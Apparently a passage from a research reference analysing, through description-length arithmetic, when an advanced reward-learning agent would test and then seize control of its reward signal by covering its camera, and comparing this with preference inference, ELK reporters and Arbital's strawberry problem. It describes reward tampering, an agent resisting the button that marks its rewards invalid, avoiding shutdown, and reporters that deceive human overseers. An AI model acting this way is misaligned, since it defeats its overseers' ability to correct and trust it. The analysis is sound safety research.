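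The assumption is plausible, but it has to hold for every sufficiently accurate model. A model might represent the room slightly less accurately and use the few cells this frees for a rough representation of the outside. Nobody has proved this impossible.

The only test so far, which used the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, is small. For each of ten environments, Cohen and colleagues took the smallest of the above-median neural-network agents and compared the width of its widest layer with the number of dimensions in the environment's state. Width generally rose with dimension, from 20 for a two-dimensional task to 1,600 for a 24-dimensional one, but the agent for a three-dimensional task had a width of only 8, and the agent for another 24-dimensional task had a width of only 400. The assumption is about adding a city to an existing model of a room, so testing it directly would require pairs of environments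 where one contains the other, and they found no such data.

A stronger penalty, meaning a smaller β, also has a drawback. The agent sometimes hands control to a human mentor in order to learn, and the paper's upper limit on how much it does so is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true model. If the true model needs a lot of memory, a smaller β reduces that weight and loosens the limit.

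The prior also does not favour world-state hypotheses as such. Suppose the operators ask for a new cancer treatment and want the reward to stand for the number of patients it will cure. Those patients are outside the room, so a hypothesis that ties reward to their recovery has to work out the treatment's effects before the episode ends, which takes memory. The hypothesis that reward is the number the operator types can leave the patients out. If the world-state hypothesis needs 500 more cells, β = ½ lowers D by 500 bits. The paper accepts that its agent therefore has an incentive to offer a convincing treatment, which has to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference.

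## What can data and experiments settle, and when would the agent run the experiment?

If neither the programming language nor the prior fixes the sign of D, perhaps the agent's experience can. Ordinary experience can't, because it leaves the odds at their prior value. Mistakes in the reward can move the odds a long way towards the signal hypothesis, and so can the experiment with the sheet of paper. Whether the agent bothers to run that experiment depends on how D compares with what it stands to gain. (Calculations below that name no source are this reference's own working, and the rule lengths in them are invented.)

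### Records that fit both hypotheses

If a hypothesis gives a record probability P, encoding the record with its help takes −log₂ P bits, so in bits Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

**D after the data = D + (bits for the record under the signal hypothesis) − (bits for the record under the world-state hypothesis)**

The added terms cancel whenever the two hypotheses predict the record equally well, even if neither is certain of any reward. If each gives every reward in the record a probability of 0.9, a thousand rewards take about 152 bits under either hypothesis and a million take about 152,000, but D doesn't change.

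*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists a well-known philosophical puzzle of the same form. One hypothesis is that all emeralds are green. Another is that emeralds found until 2020 are green and all later ones are blue. Every green emerald found before the cut-off supports both hypotheses equally well.

That puzzle is settled once 2020 arrives, whatever anyone does. But the two reward hypotheses make different predictions only when something comes between the world and the signal, which might never happen in a well-run installation.

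It can happen by accident, though. On Hear This Idea, Cohen and his interviewers discussed a video game in which a star always sits at the right-hand edge of the screen, so an agent can't tell whether reward comes from reaching the star or from going right. When the agent reaches a level with the star on the left, Cohen thinks it should try whichever goal it finds more plausible and immediately learn from the result. This works only if the agent still sees its reward. In the magic-box example, a bird landing in front of the camera would also let the agent tell the two hypotheses apart.

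### Rewards that misreport the world

The hospital agent is meant to get a reward of 1 when the patient is well and 0 when she isn't. It can also read her charts. Of its first 1,000 rewards, 10 are wrong. These errors refute the plain world-state rule, but not a rule with a noise term, such as "reward matches the patient's health, except that 1% of readings are flipped at random". That rule doesn't identify the flipped readings, so a full description of the record has to mark them separately.

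*Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) gives the standard formula for encoding a string of zeros and ones like this. If k of n readings are wrong, marking them takes

**n × H(k/n) bits, where H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)**

H(0.01) is about 0.081 bits per reward, so marking the ten errors among 1,000 rewards takes about 81 bits. Stating how many errors there are, from 0 to 1,000, takes about 10 more. Marking the errors takes more bits in a longer record, about 808 for 10,000 rewards at the same error rate.

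Now suppose all the errors happened when low sun shone on the sensor. A signal hypothesis that includes a 40-bit description of how sunlight affects the sensor predicts every one of them, and those 40 bits are needed only once. If D was +30 without the errors, it is 30 + 40 − 91 = −21 after 1,000 rewards and about −750 after 10,000.

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes the general pattern. A two-part code names one of nine candidate codes once, which takes log₂ 9 bits, or about 3.2. As the record grows, those bits matter less and less, and the two-part code starts to behave like whichever candidate compresses the record best.

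Real reward errors are often predictable in this way. Everitt and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent got high rewards by circling in a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Random noise describes these errors poorly, because the rewards on every lap fit the hypothesis that reward comes from hitting targets and contradict the hypothesis that it comes from racing well. They point out that most reinforcement-learning methods can handle a noisy reward, but this problem is harder because the observed reward may not be right even on average.

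Errors that neither hypothesis can predict give the signal hypothesis no advantage. If static in the sensor's cable flips 1% of the readings at random, no model of the cable can predict which ones, so the signal hypothesis also needs the 81 bits. Defining reward as the number after the flip doesn't help, since the agent is trying to predict that number. The exception is when the flipped number also appears elsewhere in the agent's observations, for instance on a bedside monitor fed by the same cable. Both hypotheses then have to encode the monitor's readings anyway, and the signal hypothesis can take the reward from them without any extra bits.

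A world-state rule can also include the explanation. "The patient's health, flipped when low sun hits the sensor" takes about the same extra 40 bits to specify, which brings D back to roughly +30. But an agent that believes this rule has also learned that pointing a bright lamp at the sensor turns a 0 into a 1.

Finally, the agent can recognise an error only if it has another source of information about the patient's condition. Without the charts, ten unexpected zeros could mean that the patient had ten bad afternoons.

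### Covering the camera

The agent can use the sheet of paper instead of waiting for an error. If the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds up a 1 and receives a reward of 1, the probability of the plain world-state hypothesis drops to zero, however large D was.

A single test can't rule out a world-state rule with a noise term, because the mismatch might be a random error. With binary rewards and 1% noise, the rule assigns each mismatch a probability of 0.01 and the signal hypothesis assigns it a probability of 1, so each mismatch lowers D by log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits. If D starts at +20, three mismatches bring the odds to about even, and a fourth makes the signal hypothesis nearly 100 times likelier.

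If the agent had received 0.4 despite the paper, the camera version of the signal hypothesis would have been wrong. But the 0.4 must have reached the agent somehow, perhaps through a cable plugged directly into the box. "Reward is the number on the cable" is also a signal hypothesis, and the agent could test it by tampering with the cable.

No received reward can contradict the signal hypothesis when it refers to the last point of the channel, because that version is true by definition. Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent can never "disambiguate the message from the referent", where the referent is what the message is about. Although the agent can discover that its reward doesn't follow the box, it can't discover that its reward follows the box rather than whatever delivers the box's number.

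### Patching the world-state hypothesis

After the test, the agent can keep the box in its theory by adding an exception. The shortest one that comes to mind is "the box's number, except at step 5,017, when the reward was 1". The tutorial on minimum description length gives a simple code that takes 2 log₂ k + 1 bits to encode the whole number k, which is about 26 bits for 5,017. Encoding the reward takes another 8 bits, so the exception adds 34 bits to the theory. With this exception, the theory still predicts that a second sheet of paper will have no effect. If the agent runs ten tests, ten separate exceptions add about 340 bits.

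Under a more general patch, reward is the box's number unless something covers it, in which case reward is the number on the cover. Suppose this patch takes 15 bits. Those bits are needed only once, because the patch fits the result of every test with a sheet of paper.

If D was 0 before the first test, the signal hypothesis now leads this patched rule by 15 bits, or about 33,000 to 1. But if the plain box rule was initially 20 bits shorter than the signal rule, the patched rule is still 5 bits ahead. So the experiment refutes the plain world-state hypothesis, but it doesn't always leave the signal hypothesis as the most probable one.

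It makes little difference to the designers whether the agent believes the patched rule or the signal hypothesis. Both predict a reward of 1 when a sheet with a 1 on it covers the box, so either gives the agent the same reason to hold up the sheet. Their predictions differ only for other kinds of interference, such as changing the number on the wire. An agent could patch those too, with "the box's number unless the channel carries something else". That rule predicts the same reward as the signal hypothesis for every possible action, so it is a longer way of stating the same hypothesis.

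*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* also discusses ad hoc hypotheses, which people think of only after seeing the data. Strictly speaking, a Bayesian has to choose the set of hypotheses in advance, which scientists seldom do. An agent with a universal prior does, because its prior already covers every patched rule and weights each one by its length. A patch therefore adds the same number of bits to a rule's length whether the agent notices it before or after the test.

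A value learner that models its channel can also read the 1 as a false report about a world that is still at 0.4. To do so, it needs evidence about the world that doesn't come through the same camera.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, where at most one state can corrupt what the agent sees. An ordinary reinforcement learner sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. It can rule out only one of the four combinations of true rewards, the one in which both readings are wrong. If the agent can also see each state's reward from the other state, and the two readings of each reward agree, it knows both true rewards, because a reading could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

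For the box, that could mean three cameras on different walls. If someone covers one, the agent goes with the other two. But this works only if the agent knows that at most one camera is unreliable.

### Marking rewards as invalid

Cohen's button lets operators mark a training reward as invalid, which should lengthen the signal hypothesis. How many bits this adds depends on what the agent learns from a press.

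If a press only withholds the reward, there is no reading for either hypothesis to match. Cohen says the signal hypothesis can then assign any value to those steps. If it assigns the number in front of the camera, the original rule still fits and D doesn't change.

If the agent learns from a button press that the number was wrong, the original rule no longer fits. Cohen suggests changing it to something like "the number the camera sees, but 0 while the button is down". If the added clause takes 25 bits, D rises by 25.

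Pressing the button more often doesn't raise D any further, because the same clause covers every press. Holding up a screen instead of a sheet of paper doesn't raise it either. To add another 25 bits, the designers need a kind of exception that the existing clause doesn't cover.

Cohen offered the button only as an idea to investigate. He stressed on the Hear This Idea podcast that its only purpose is to make one of the agent's hypotheses more complex, not to make tampering harder. The button could even backfire, because an agent that came to believe the longer rule anyway would have a reason to stop people from pressing it.

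### How large can D be before testing isn't worthwhile?

Let p be the probability that the agent gives the signal hypothesis. Testing costs it c in lost reward. If the signal hypothesis is true, finding that out lets the agent collect G more reward over the rest of the time it cares about. If the world-state hypothesis is true, the agent has paid c and learned nothing that changes its plans. Testing is therefore worthwhile when

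**p × G > c**

When D is more than a few bits above zero, p is about 2^(−D), which gives

**D < log₂(G/c), approximately**

For c = 1 and G = 1,000,000, the limit is about 20 bits. The agent would run the test even if it thought the world-state hypothesis was nearly a million times likelier. (The exact limit is log₂(G/c − 1), but the 1 matters only when G is close to c.)

This is a simple case of a standard idea. The method in *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) balances the expected gain from a better policy against the expected loss from taking an action that currently looks second-best. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent incurs a penalty each time it chooses to observe a reward. The paper estimates the value of that information by comparing the policies of an agent that knows the reward and one that doesn't, and G measures the same kind of difference. The number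 of rewards the paper's algorithm chooses to observe also depends on the size of the penalty and how many episodes are left.

G grows with the agent's horizon. In the table, the agent gets one reward per second, controlling the camera adds 0.5 to each reward, and running the test reduces total reward by 1.

| Rewards the agent cares about | Time | G | Agent tests if D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
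| 5 | 5 seconds | 2.5 | 0.6 bits |
| 2,000 | 33 minutes | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| 2 million | 23 days | 1 million | 20 bits |
| 2 billion | 63 years | 1 billion | 30 bits |

Each doubling of the horizon adds only one bit. At D = +60, as in the leaner version of the chess example, the agent would have to care about the next 73 billion years. At D = +5,000, no realistic horizon would be long enough.

Cohen's case of billion-to-one odds and five remaining rewards is at the opposite extreme. Even if a successful test could raise all five rewards from 0 to 1, the expected gain would be five billionths of a reward, and almost any experiment would give up more reward than that. The last row of the table shows that an agent with the same odds and two billion rewards left would be on the borderline between running the experiment and not running it.

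The limit on D for testing is also much higher than the limit for tampering without a test. In the earlier toy calculation, covering the camera for all 100 steps was the better plan only if D was below about 2.3 bits. A longer horizon doesn't change that figure, because the possible gain and loss both grow with the number of steps.

In the same example, the agent loses 0.1 by running a one-step test if the world-state hypothesis is true, since the box shows 0.4 instead of 0.5 for that step. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent can gain 0.5 on each of the 100 steps. It should therefore run the test whenever D is below about 9 bits, or about 22 bits if the horizon is a million steps.

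So an agent with D = +15 and a long horizon thinks the world-state hypothesis is far more likely, and at first it has no reason to cover the camera permanently. It holds up the sheet of paper once because the test risks so little. It receives a reward of 1, which gives it a reason to keep the camera covered.

### What else does the argument need?

The 2022 argument can therefore work with the weak claim instead of the strong one. D has to be below the testing limit, which can be well above zero. But the agent also needs an experiment that gives up little reward, a long horizon and a sensible way of exploring.

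Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that takes few resources, and in The Decoder he and Hutter add the condition that the test shouldn't risk much reward. A sheet of paper costs almost nothing, but getting caught with one might lose the agent a lot of reward. Cohen expects people to "kick up a fuss" and shut the agent down if they notice it interfering before it is powerful enough to resist.

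If the test carries a 1% risk of shutdown, and a shutdown would lose the agent a million in future reward, the expected loss from the test is about 10,000. With G still at a million, the limit falls from 20 bits to under 7. If the agent has to repeat the test four times because its rewards are noisy, the limit falls by another 2 bits. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, the agent can expect even a harmless test to be disastrous.

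G can also be smaller than it looks, because it depends on what the agent can do with the result. For example, someone may take the paper away. If the agent has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping control of the camera, and gains nothing otherwise, G is a thousand times smaller and the limit is about 10 bits lower.

**Long horizons.** Cohen accepts that a sufficiently myopic agent, which cares only about its next few rewards, shouldn't behave this way, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time it cares about. Heavy discounting has a similar effect. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, all future rewards together count for about as much as 100 immediate ones. With a gain of 0.5 per step and a test that gives up 1 unit of reward, the limit is between 5 and 6 bits.

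A short horizon makes the agent less willing to give up reward to get information, but it can still learn from information that it gets without doing so. Cohen notes that an agent can learn from all its earlier episodes while caring only about reward in the current one. If a nurse accidentally blocks the hospital agent's sensor on Monday, then on Tuesday the agent can use what it learned from that.

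**Rational exploration.** An agent can fail to see that the test is worth running. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, warns that estimating the value of information only one step ahead can give a very limited view of what an action might teach. To run the experiment with the paper, the agent has to find a sheet, write a number on it and carry it to the camera, and it learns nothing about its reward until the last step. An agent that looks one step ahead sees no value in fetching the paper, so it may never run the test. Cohen's pessimistic agent can also decline the test, because it plans for the worst case.

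An agent that has stopped receiving rewards, and knows it, can't learn where reward comes from by covering the camera. Cohen argues that such an agent should maximise a weighted average of reward under the two hypotheses, and that a very capable one could come close to satisfying both. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and protect it, and also spend vast resources raising the number on the box. No later reward can change the weights, so if the agent's training record fitted both hypotheses equally well, the weights will always depend entirely on D.

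## How have similar simplicity comparisons come out?

Someone inferring a person's wants from her behavior is in much the same position as an agent that no longer receives rewards. Two accounts of her wants can fit everything she would ever do, so only a prior can separate them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a prior that favors short descriptions does not rule out some badly wrong accounts.

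### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward function

Researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning. People make mistakes, so what they do isn't always what would get them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split behaviour into two parts. A reward function R gives a value to each action in each state, and a *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and blunders. A pair fits the person's policy π if

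**p(R) = π**

They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so more observation can't help.

Every reward function fits, because a planner can ignore its input and output π regardless. Three of the pairs that fit are degenerate, meaning that they explain the person's behaviour without saying anything sensible about her wants:

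- She wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always outputs π.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. The reward is 1 for following π and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She always does what she least wants. The reward is −1 for following π and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

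Armstrong and Mindermann prove that all three are within a constant c of the shortest description that fits. The proof starts with the shortest pair, whatever it looks like. Run its planner on its reward function, which gives π, then wrap π in one of the three forms above. Each step is a short piece of code in any ordinary programming language, and c is the most that such a conversion can add. So

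**length of degenerate pair ≤ length of shortest pair + c**

A similar trick reverses both halves of the pair that correctly describes the person, so that the reward function is the negative of what she wants and the planner works against its reward function. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. More worryingly, the length changes by at most c bits, so description length barely distinguishes what she wants from the exact opposite.

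How reassuring that is depends on c, which Armstrong and Mindermann don't quantify. They ask only for a programming language in which c is intuitively low, since in a contrived one the right pair could be a single symbol. But even a low c can matter. By this report's own calculation, if reversing both halves added 10 bits, a universal prior would favour the person's real wants over their opposite by about 1,000 to 1. The theorem also allows the opposite wants to be 10 bits simpler, in which case the prior would favour them by the same ratio.

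Penalising running time doesn't rescue the right pair, because the planner that ignores its input takes about as long to run as π itself. (For the other two degenerate pairs, the argument needs planners that can read the reward function's source code, and the proof is only a sketch.)

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the right pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, which the theorem doesn't establish. They give three arguments. First, a sensible account of someone's wants has to specify the size of each bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Second, judgements about what counts as rational vary between cultures, and some people in experiments changed theirs after hearing an argument. Third, nobody has found a simple procedure for getting from behaviour to wants, despite a very long search.

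### Is the right pair the shortest one after all?

A critic on LessWrong accepted the theorem but attacked the conjecture. If the right pair is the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour, a degenerate pair has to contain the right pair to compute π, plus a wrapper around it. The degenerate pair is therefore longer, though still within c bits, as the theorem requires. The arguments for the conjecture make a good case that human wants and biases are complicated, but they don't identify anything shorter that produces the same behaviour.

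The critic also worried that the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain the history of the world with laws and initial conditions, and that explanation also has degenerate versions, such as one with no initial conditions and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

Armstrong replied that the right pair contains information the behaviour alone doesn't. It implies how far each action falls short of what the person wants, which is a complicated quantity. In the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is the same at every step. He compared the two kinds of pair to zip files. If one file unpacks to a picture and another unpacks to the same picture plus an unrelated one, the second file must be larger.

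The critic thought this begged the question. If the shortest program for the person's behaviour already contains her wants and biases as separate parts, the second picture adds no length. Armstrong accepted that a simple route from behaviour to biases might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence that it doesn't. I think the critic is right that the conjecture remains unproved. The result about reversed wants doesn't depend on it, though, because even if the right pair is the shortest, its opposite is at most c bits longer.

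Another commenter suggested using what people say. Someone who says she would be exercising if she were more rational seems to be identifying part of her behaviour as a mistake. Armstrong answered that speaking is also behaviour, and that treating a remark as a sincere report requires an assumption that we can't get from observation. He and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and think people judge each other's wants successfully because they share these assumptions.

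An appendix to the paper considers another kind of evidence. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think from her cards that she is likely to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations. If we could read the algorithm in her head, we might find that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above a half, or that it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below a half. That would tell us why she called, provided that we knew what each variable in the algorithm stood for.

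### Does the proof work for rewards?

The same proof would work for D if a world-state program with a relabeled output counted as a signal hypothesis. We could take the shortest world-state program that fits the agent's rewards, add a line that copies the number it computes into a variable called "channel reading", and output that variable as the reward. This would add only a few bits, so D could never be more than a few bits above zero, and we would have a proof of the weak claim.

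A copy that always equals the original doesn't count as a signal hypothesis, because it adds no new predictions. The same applies to the chess-only agent's memory cell. A real signal hypothesis needs extra code that lets the copy and the original differ, and that code can be long.

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof avoids this obstacle because every pair that fits predicts the same behaviour in every possible situation. This makes their problem harder than the agent's in practice, since no experiment could distinguish the pairs, but it also makes their theorem much easier to prove.

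### A reporter that describes the world, or what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a comparison closer to the magic box. An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. One part, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve plans whose forecasts look good. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. To forecast what the camera will show afterwards, the predictor must represent the trick somehow.

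So the designers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms and answers from that.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

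The translator corresponds to the world-state hypothesis and the simulator to the signal hypothesis. If people mislabel a training case, the simulator copies the mistake and so fits the training data better than the translator, just as a theory about the button fits better when somebody presses it for a scarf. If people make no mistakes, Christiano and colleagues think it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

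The simulator could well be simpler. It needs only the forecast video, the planned actions and a model of how people draw conclusions. The translator is like a dictionary with an entry for every concept people might ask about. To check on the diamond, for example, it might need to test whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor are equal.

The following example and its numbers are invented for this report. Suppose people have 500 relevant concepts, and the translator needs a dictionary that links each concept to two of the predictor's variables. In a predictor with 1,000 variables, naming one takes about 10 bits, so the dictionary takes about 10,000 bits. In a predictor with a million variables, naming one takes about 20 bits, so the dictionary takes about 20,000. If the simulator's model of human reasoning takes 15,000 bits, the translator is about 5,000 bits shorter than the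 simulator with the small predictor and about 5,000 bits longer with the large one. If the predictor already models people, the simulator can reuse that model and save most of its 15,000 bits, just as a shared world model saves bits.

### Penalties that were meant to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work in the worst case. One person proposes a method, and another tries to describe a situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. A plain penalty on complexity or computing time can fail when the predictor has a huge number of variables and connections, because the translator then has so much to translate. They therefore try several more specific penalties.

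One proposal penalises a reporter for reading results that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. The simulator needs the rest of the video, because a clue may appear later, such as a tear in the fake picture. The penalty also covers the reporter's own computation, to stop a reporter from reading only early results and redoing the rest of the predictor's work itself.

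This fails for a careful thief who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals it only if nobody can detect the theft. Once he has rigged the camera, it is certain that nobody will believe he stole the diamond, though whether he will steal it is still uncertain. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so, which means it answers earlier than the translator and can be wrong.

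Another penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator works only with the predictor it was built for, whereas a simulator that reads only the video and the actions could work with almost any. But the simulator can avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it finds a different one. The check needs a description of that predictor, which can be short even when the predictor is enormous. For example, a physics simulation might track a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

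Christiano and colleagues also consider comparing a reporter's answers across cases. If two situations look almost identical and tampering is obvious in only one, a simulator will report it only there, and people might notice the pattern. A more sophisticated bad reporter could try to appear consistent under every check people can apply. This work would depend mainly on how people reason, so it might not grow with the size of the predictor. They call their argument that the comparison could fail this way "very far from watertight".

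Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then offered prizes for better ideas, and *ELK prize results* describes the main families among the 197 proposals. One prize-winner proposed penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. In a series of thefts, for example, a thief might put up a fake picture faster each time, until one goes up between two frames of the video. That theft is almost identical to the one before, so the translator's answers barely change, but the simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". However, a small change in the predictor's internal state might not mean a small change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting "not" is a small edit with a large effect.

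Several of the replies to these proposals assume that the simulator is "much simpler and faster" than the translator. This is a fair assumption when looking for a method that never fails, but it is poor evidence about which reporter would be simpler in a real system, because nobody measured either one. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

The Alignment Research Center relied less on simplicity in later work. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes hypothetical scientists who watch two cells in the Game of Life without knowing its rules. The second cell lights up 100 steps after the first about 100 times more often than chance would predict. The scientists guess that an object, which they call a glider, travels between the cells, and they look for it inside a model trained to predict the cells' readings.

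The Center originally hoped that the simplest explanation of the pattern would mention gliders and leave out rarer causes. It still considers this approach better than the other penalties, but doesn't expect it to work every time. Its newer method raises an alarm if any explanation covers the training cases but not the new one. This would also flag a real glider that came from an unusual source. The Center's tentative fix is to use both cells to identify the last cause they share, though it isn't sure this will work either.

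*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) studies the same problem more experimentally, looking for patterns inside a network that point to the truth even when the network's output is false.

In the magic box, an agent that covers the camera automatically receives another reward, which lets it tell which of its hypotheses is right. In the vault, a reporter that wrongly says the diamond is safe gets no such correction, because people label only the cases they are sure about. If they also labelled the doubtful cases, their labels would record what they believed and so would favour the simulator. A small difference in simplicity could therefore matter more for the reporter than for an agent that can test its hypotheses.

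### Strawberries and pixels

Yudkowsky's strawberry example contains two signals, the camera's image and the teacher's verdict. The argument about the button and the scarf concerned the verdict. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* is about the image. A system that learns to recognise strawberries through a webcam might learn a concept about the fruit that causes the image, or one about the image itself. If it has the second concept and wants strawberries, it can hold a picture of one in front of the webcam. (Arbital calls the fruit a "proximal" cause of the image, whereas Cohen uses "proximal" for the signal. The distinction is the same.)

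Arbital proposes a toy version of the problem, which it describes as still pretty difficult. The task is to build an algorithm that:

- has a causal model of its environment;
- can learn concepts about anything in that model, including its own sensory data;
- can learn a goal and pursue it;
- could fool its own senses or make fake objects;
- pursues the real thing anyway.

The problem requires that the algorithm be able to cheat, because a system that can't represent pixels or can't fake a strawberry would pass without solving anything. Arbital doesn't claim that either concept is simpler and leaves the problem open.

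An image takes many more bits to specify than a reward number, because strawberries look different from every angle and in every light. Suppose a rule about pixels has to list 1,000 kinds of image at 50 bits each, or 50,000 bits, while the world model's criterion for a strawberry takes 60. (These numbers are also invented for this reference.) The pixel rule can be much shorter if it reuses that criterion, as in "an image of the kind that a strawberry would produce". If the extra words take 20 bits, the rule takes 80, which is still 20 more than the rule about the fruit, because it contains that rule and also has to describe the image's relation to the fruit.

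The intended concept is the shorter one if the learner has a causal model. Without one, the learner can't shorten the description this way and can choose only among functions of pixels.

But if the agent has to model the teacher anyway, a rule that points to her verdict is 40 bits shorter than the criterion, as in the earlier count. So the sign of D can depend on which signal we compare with the fruit.

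### Why is a thought about the fruit and not the light?

Cohen said on Hear This Idea that he took the words "proximal" and "distal" from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in the philosophy of mind. When you see a strawberry, light bounces off the fruit, forms a pattern on your retina and sets off signals in your nerves. The strawberry and the pattern are both normal causes of the mental state that results. If a mental state represents whatever normally causes it, the puzzle is to explain why this one represents the strawberry and not the pattern.

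The retina seems to be the better candidate. A wax strawberry can put you in the same mental state as a real one, but only by producing a suitable pattern on your retina. The magic box example has the same asymmetry.

One reply appeals to constancy. You recognise the same strawberry close up, across the room, in shade and upside down, though each view produces a different pattern on the retina. The strawberry is the one thing these experiences have in common, so it is the natural candidate for what they are about.

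A sceptic can answer that your mental state represents a long list of alternative patterns. One response uses description length. The list is enormous, and the only short way to summarise it seems to be to mention strawberries. This is the same argument as the pixel count, and it makes D positive. But it also assumes that a thought is about whatever has the shortest description, which a philosopher may well reject.

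When the signal is a single number, constancy can favour the signal over the world. In the botanical garden, the operator might type 0.6 because of weeds, greenfly or a flooded path. These are very different states of the garden, and the number is what stays constant across them, as the strawberry did before. The garden is equally constant only if the robot's world model already treats "how well the garden is doing" as one quantity, which stays at 0.6 in all three cases. With the magic box, there is one number at each end of the channel, so constancy favours neither.

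Designers could try to restore the variety by sending the box's number to the agent as an image, a spoken word and a voltage, and having the agent work out its reward from all three. A rule that refers to the box would take 20 bits, while one that refers to all three readings would take 60, plus a few more to combine them. This resembles the Alignment Research Center's idea of using two cells to pick out a glider. But the advantage disappears if a program combines the readings into one reward before the agent receives them, since "the combined number" takes only about 20 bits to specify. AIXI requires exactly one reward number at each step, so it couldn't use the version with separate readings.

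The philosophical puzzle also starts from near-universal agreement that seeing a strawberry is about the strawberry, and that a person fooled by a wax one has made a mistake. Philosophers want a theory that explains this. There is no similar agreement that an agent's reward is really about the box. An agent that maximises the number it receives makes no mistake about its reward when it holds up the sheet of paper.
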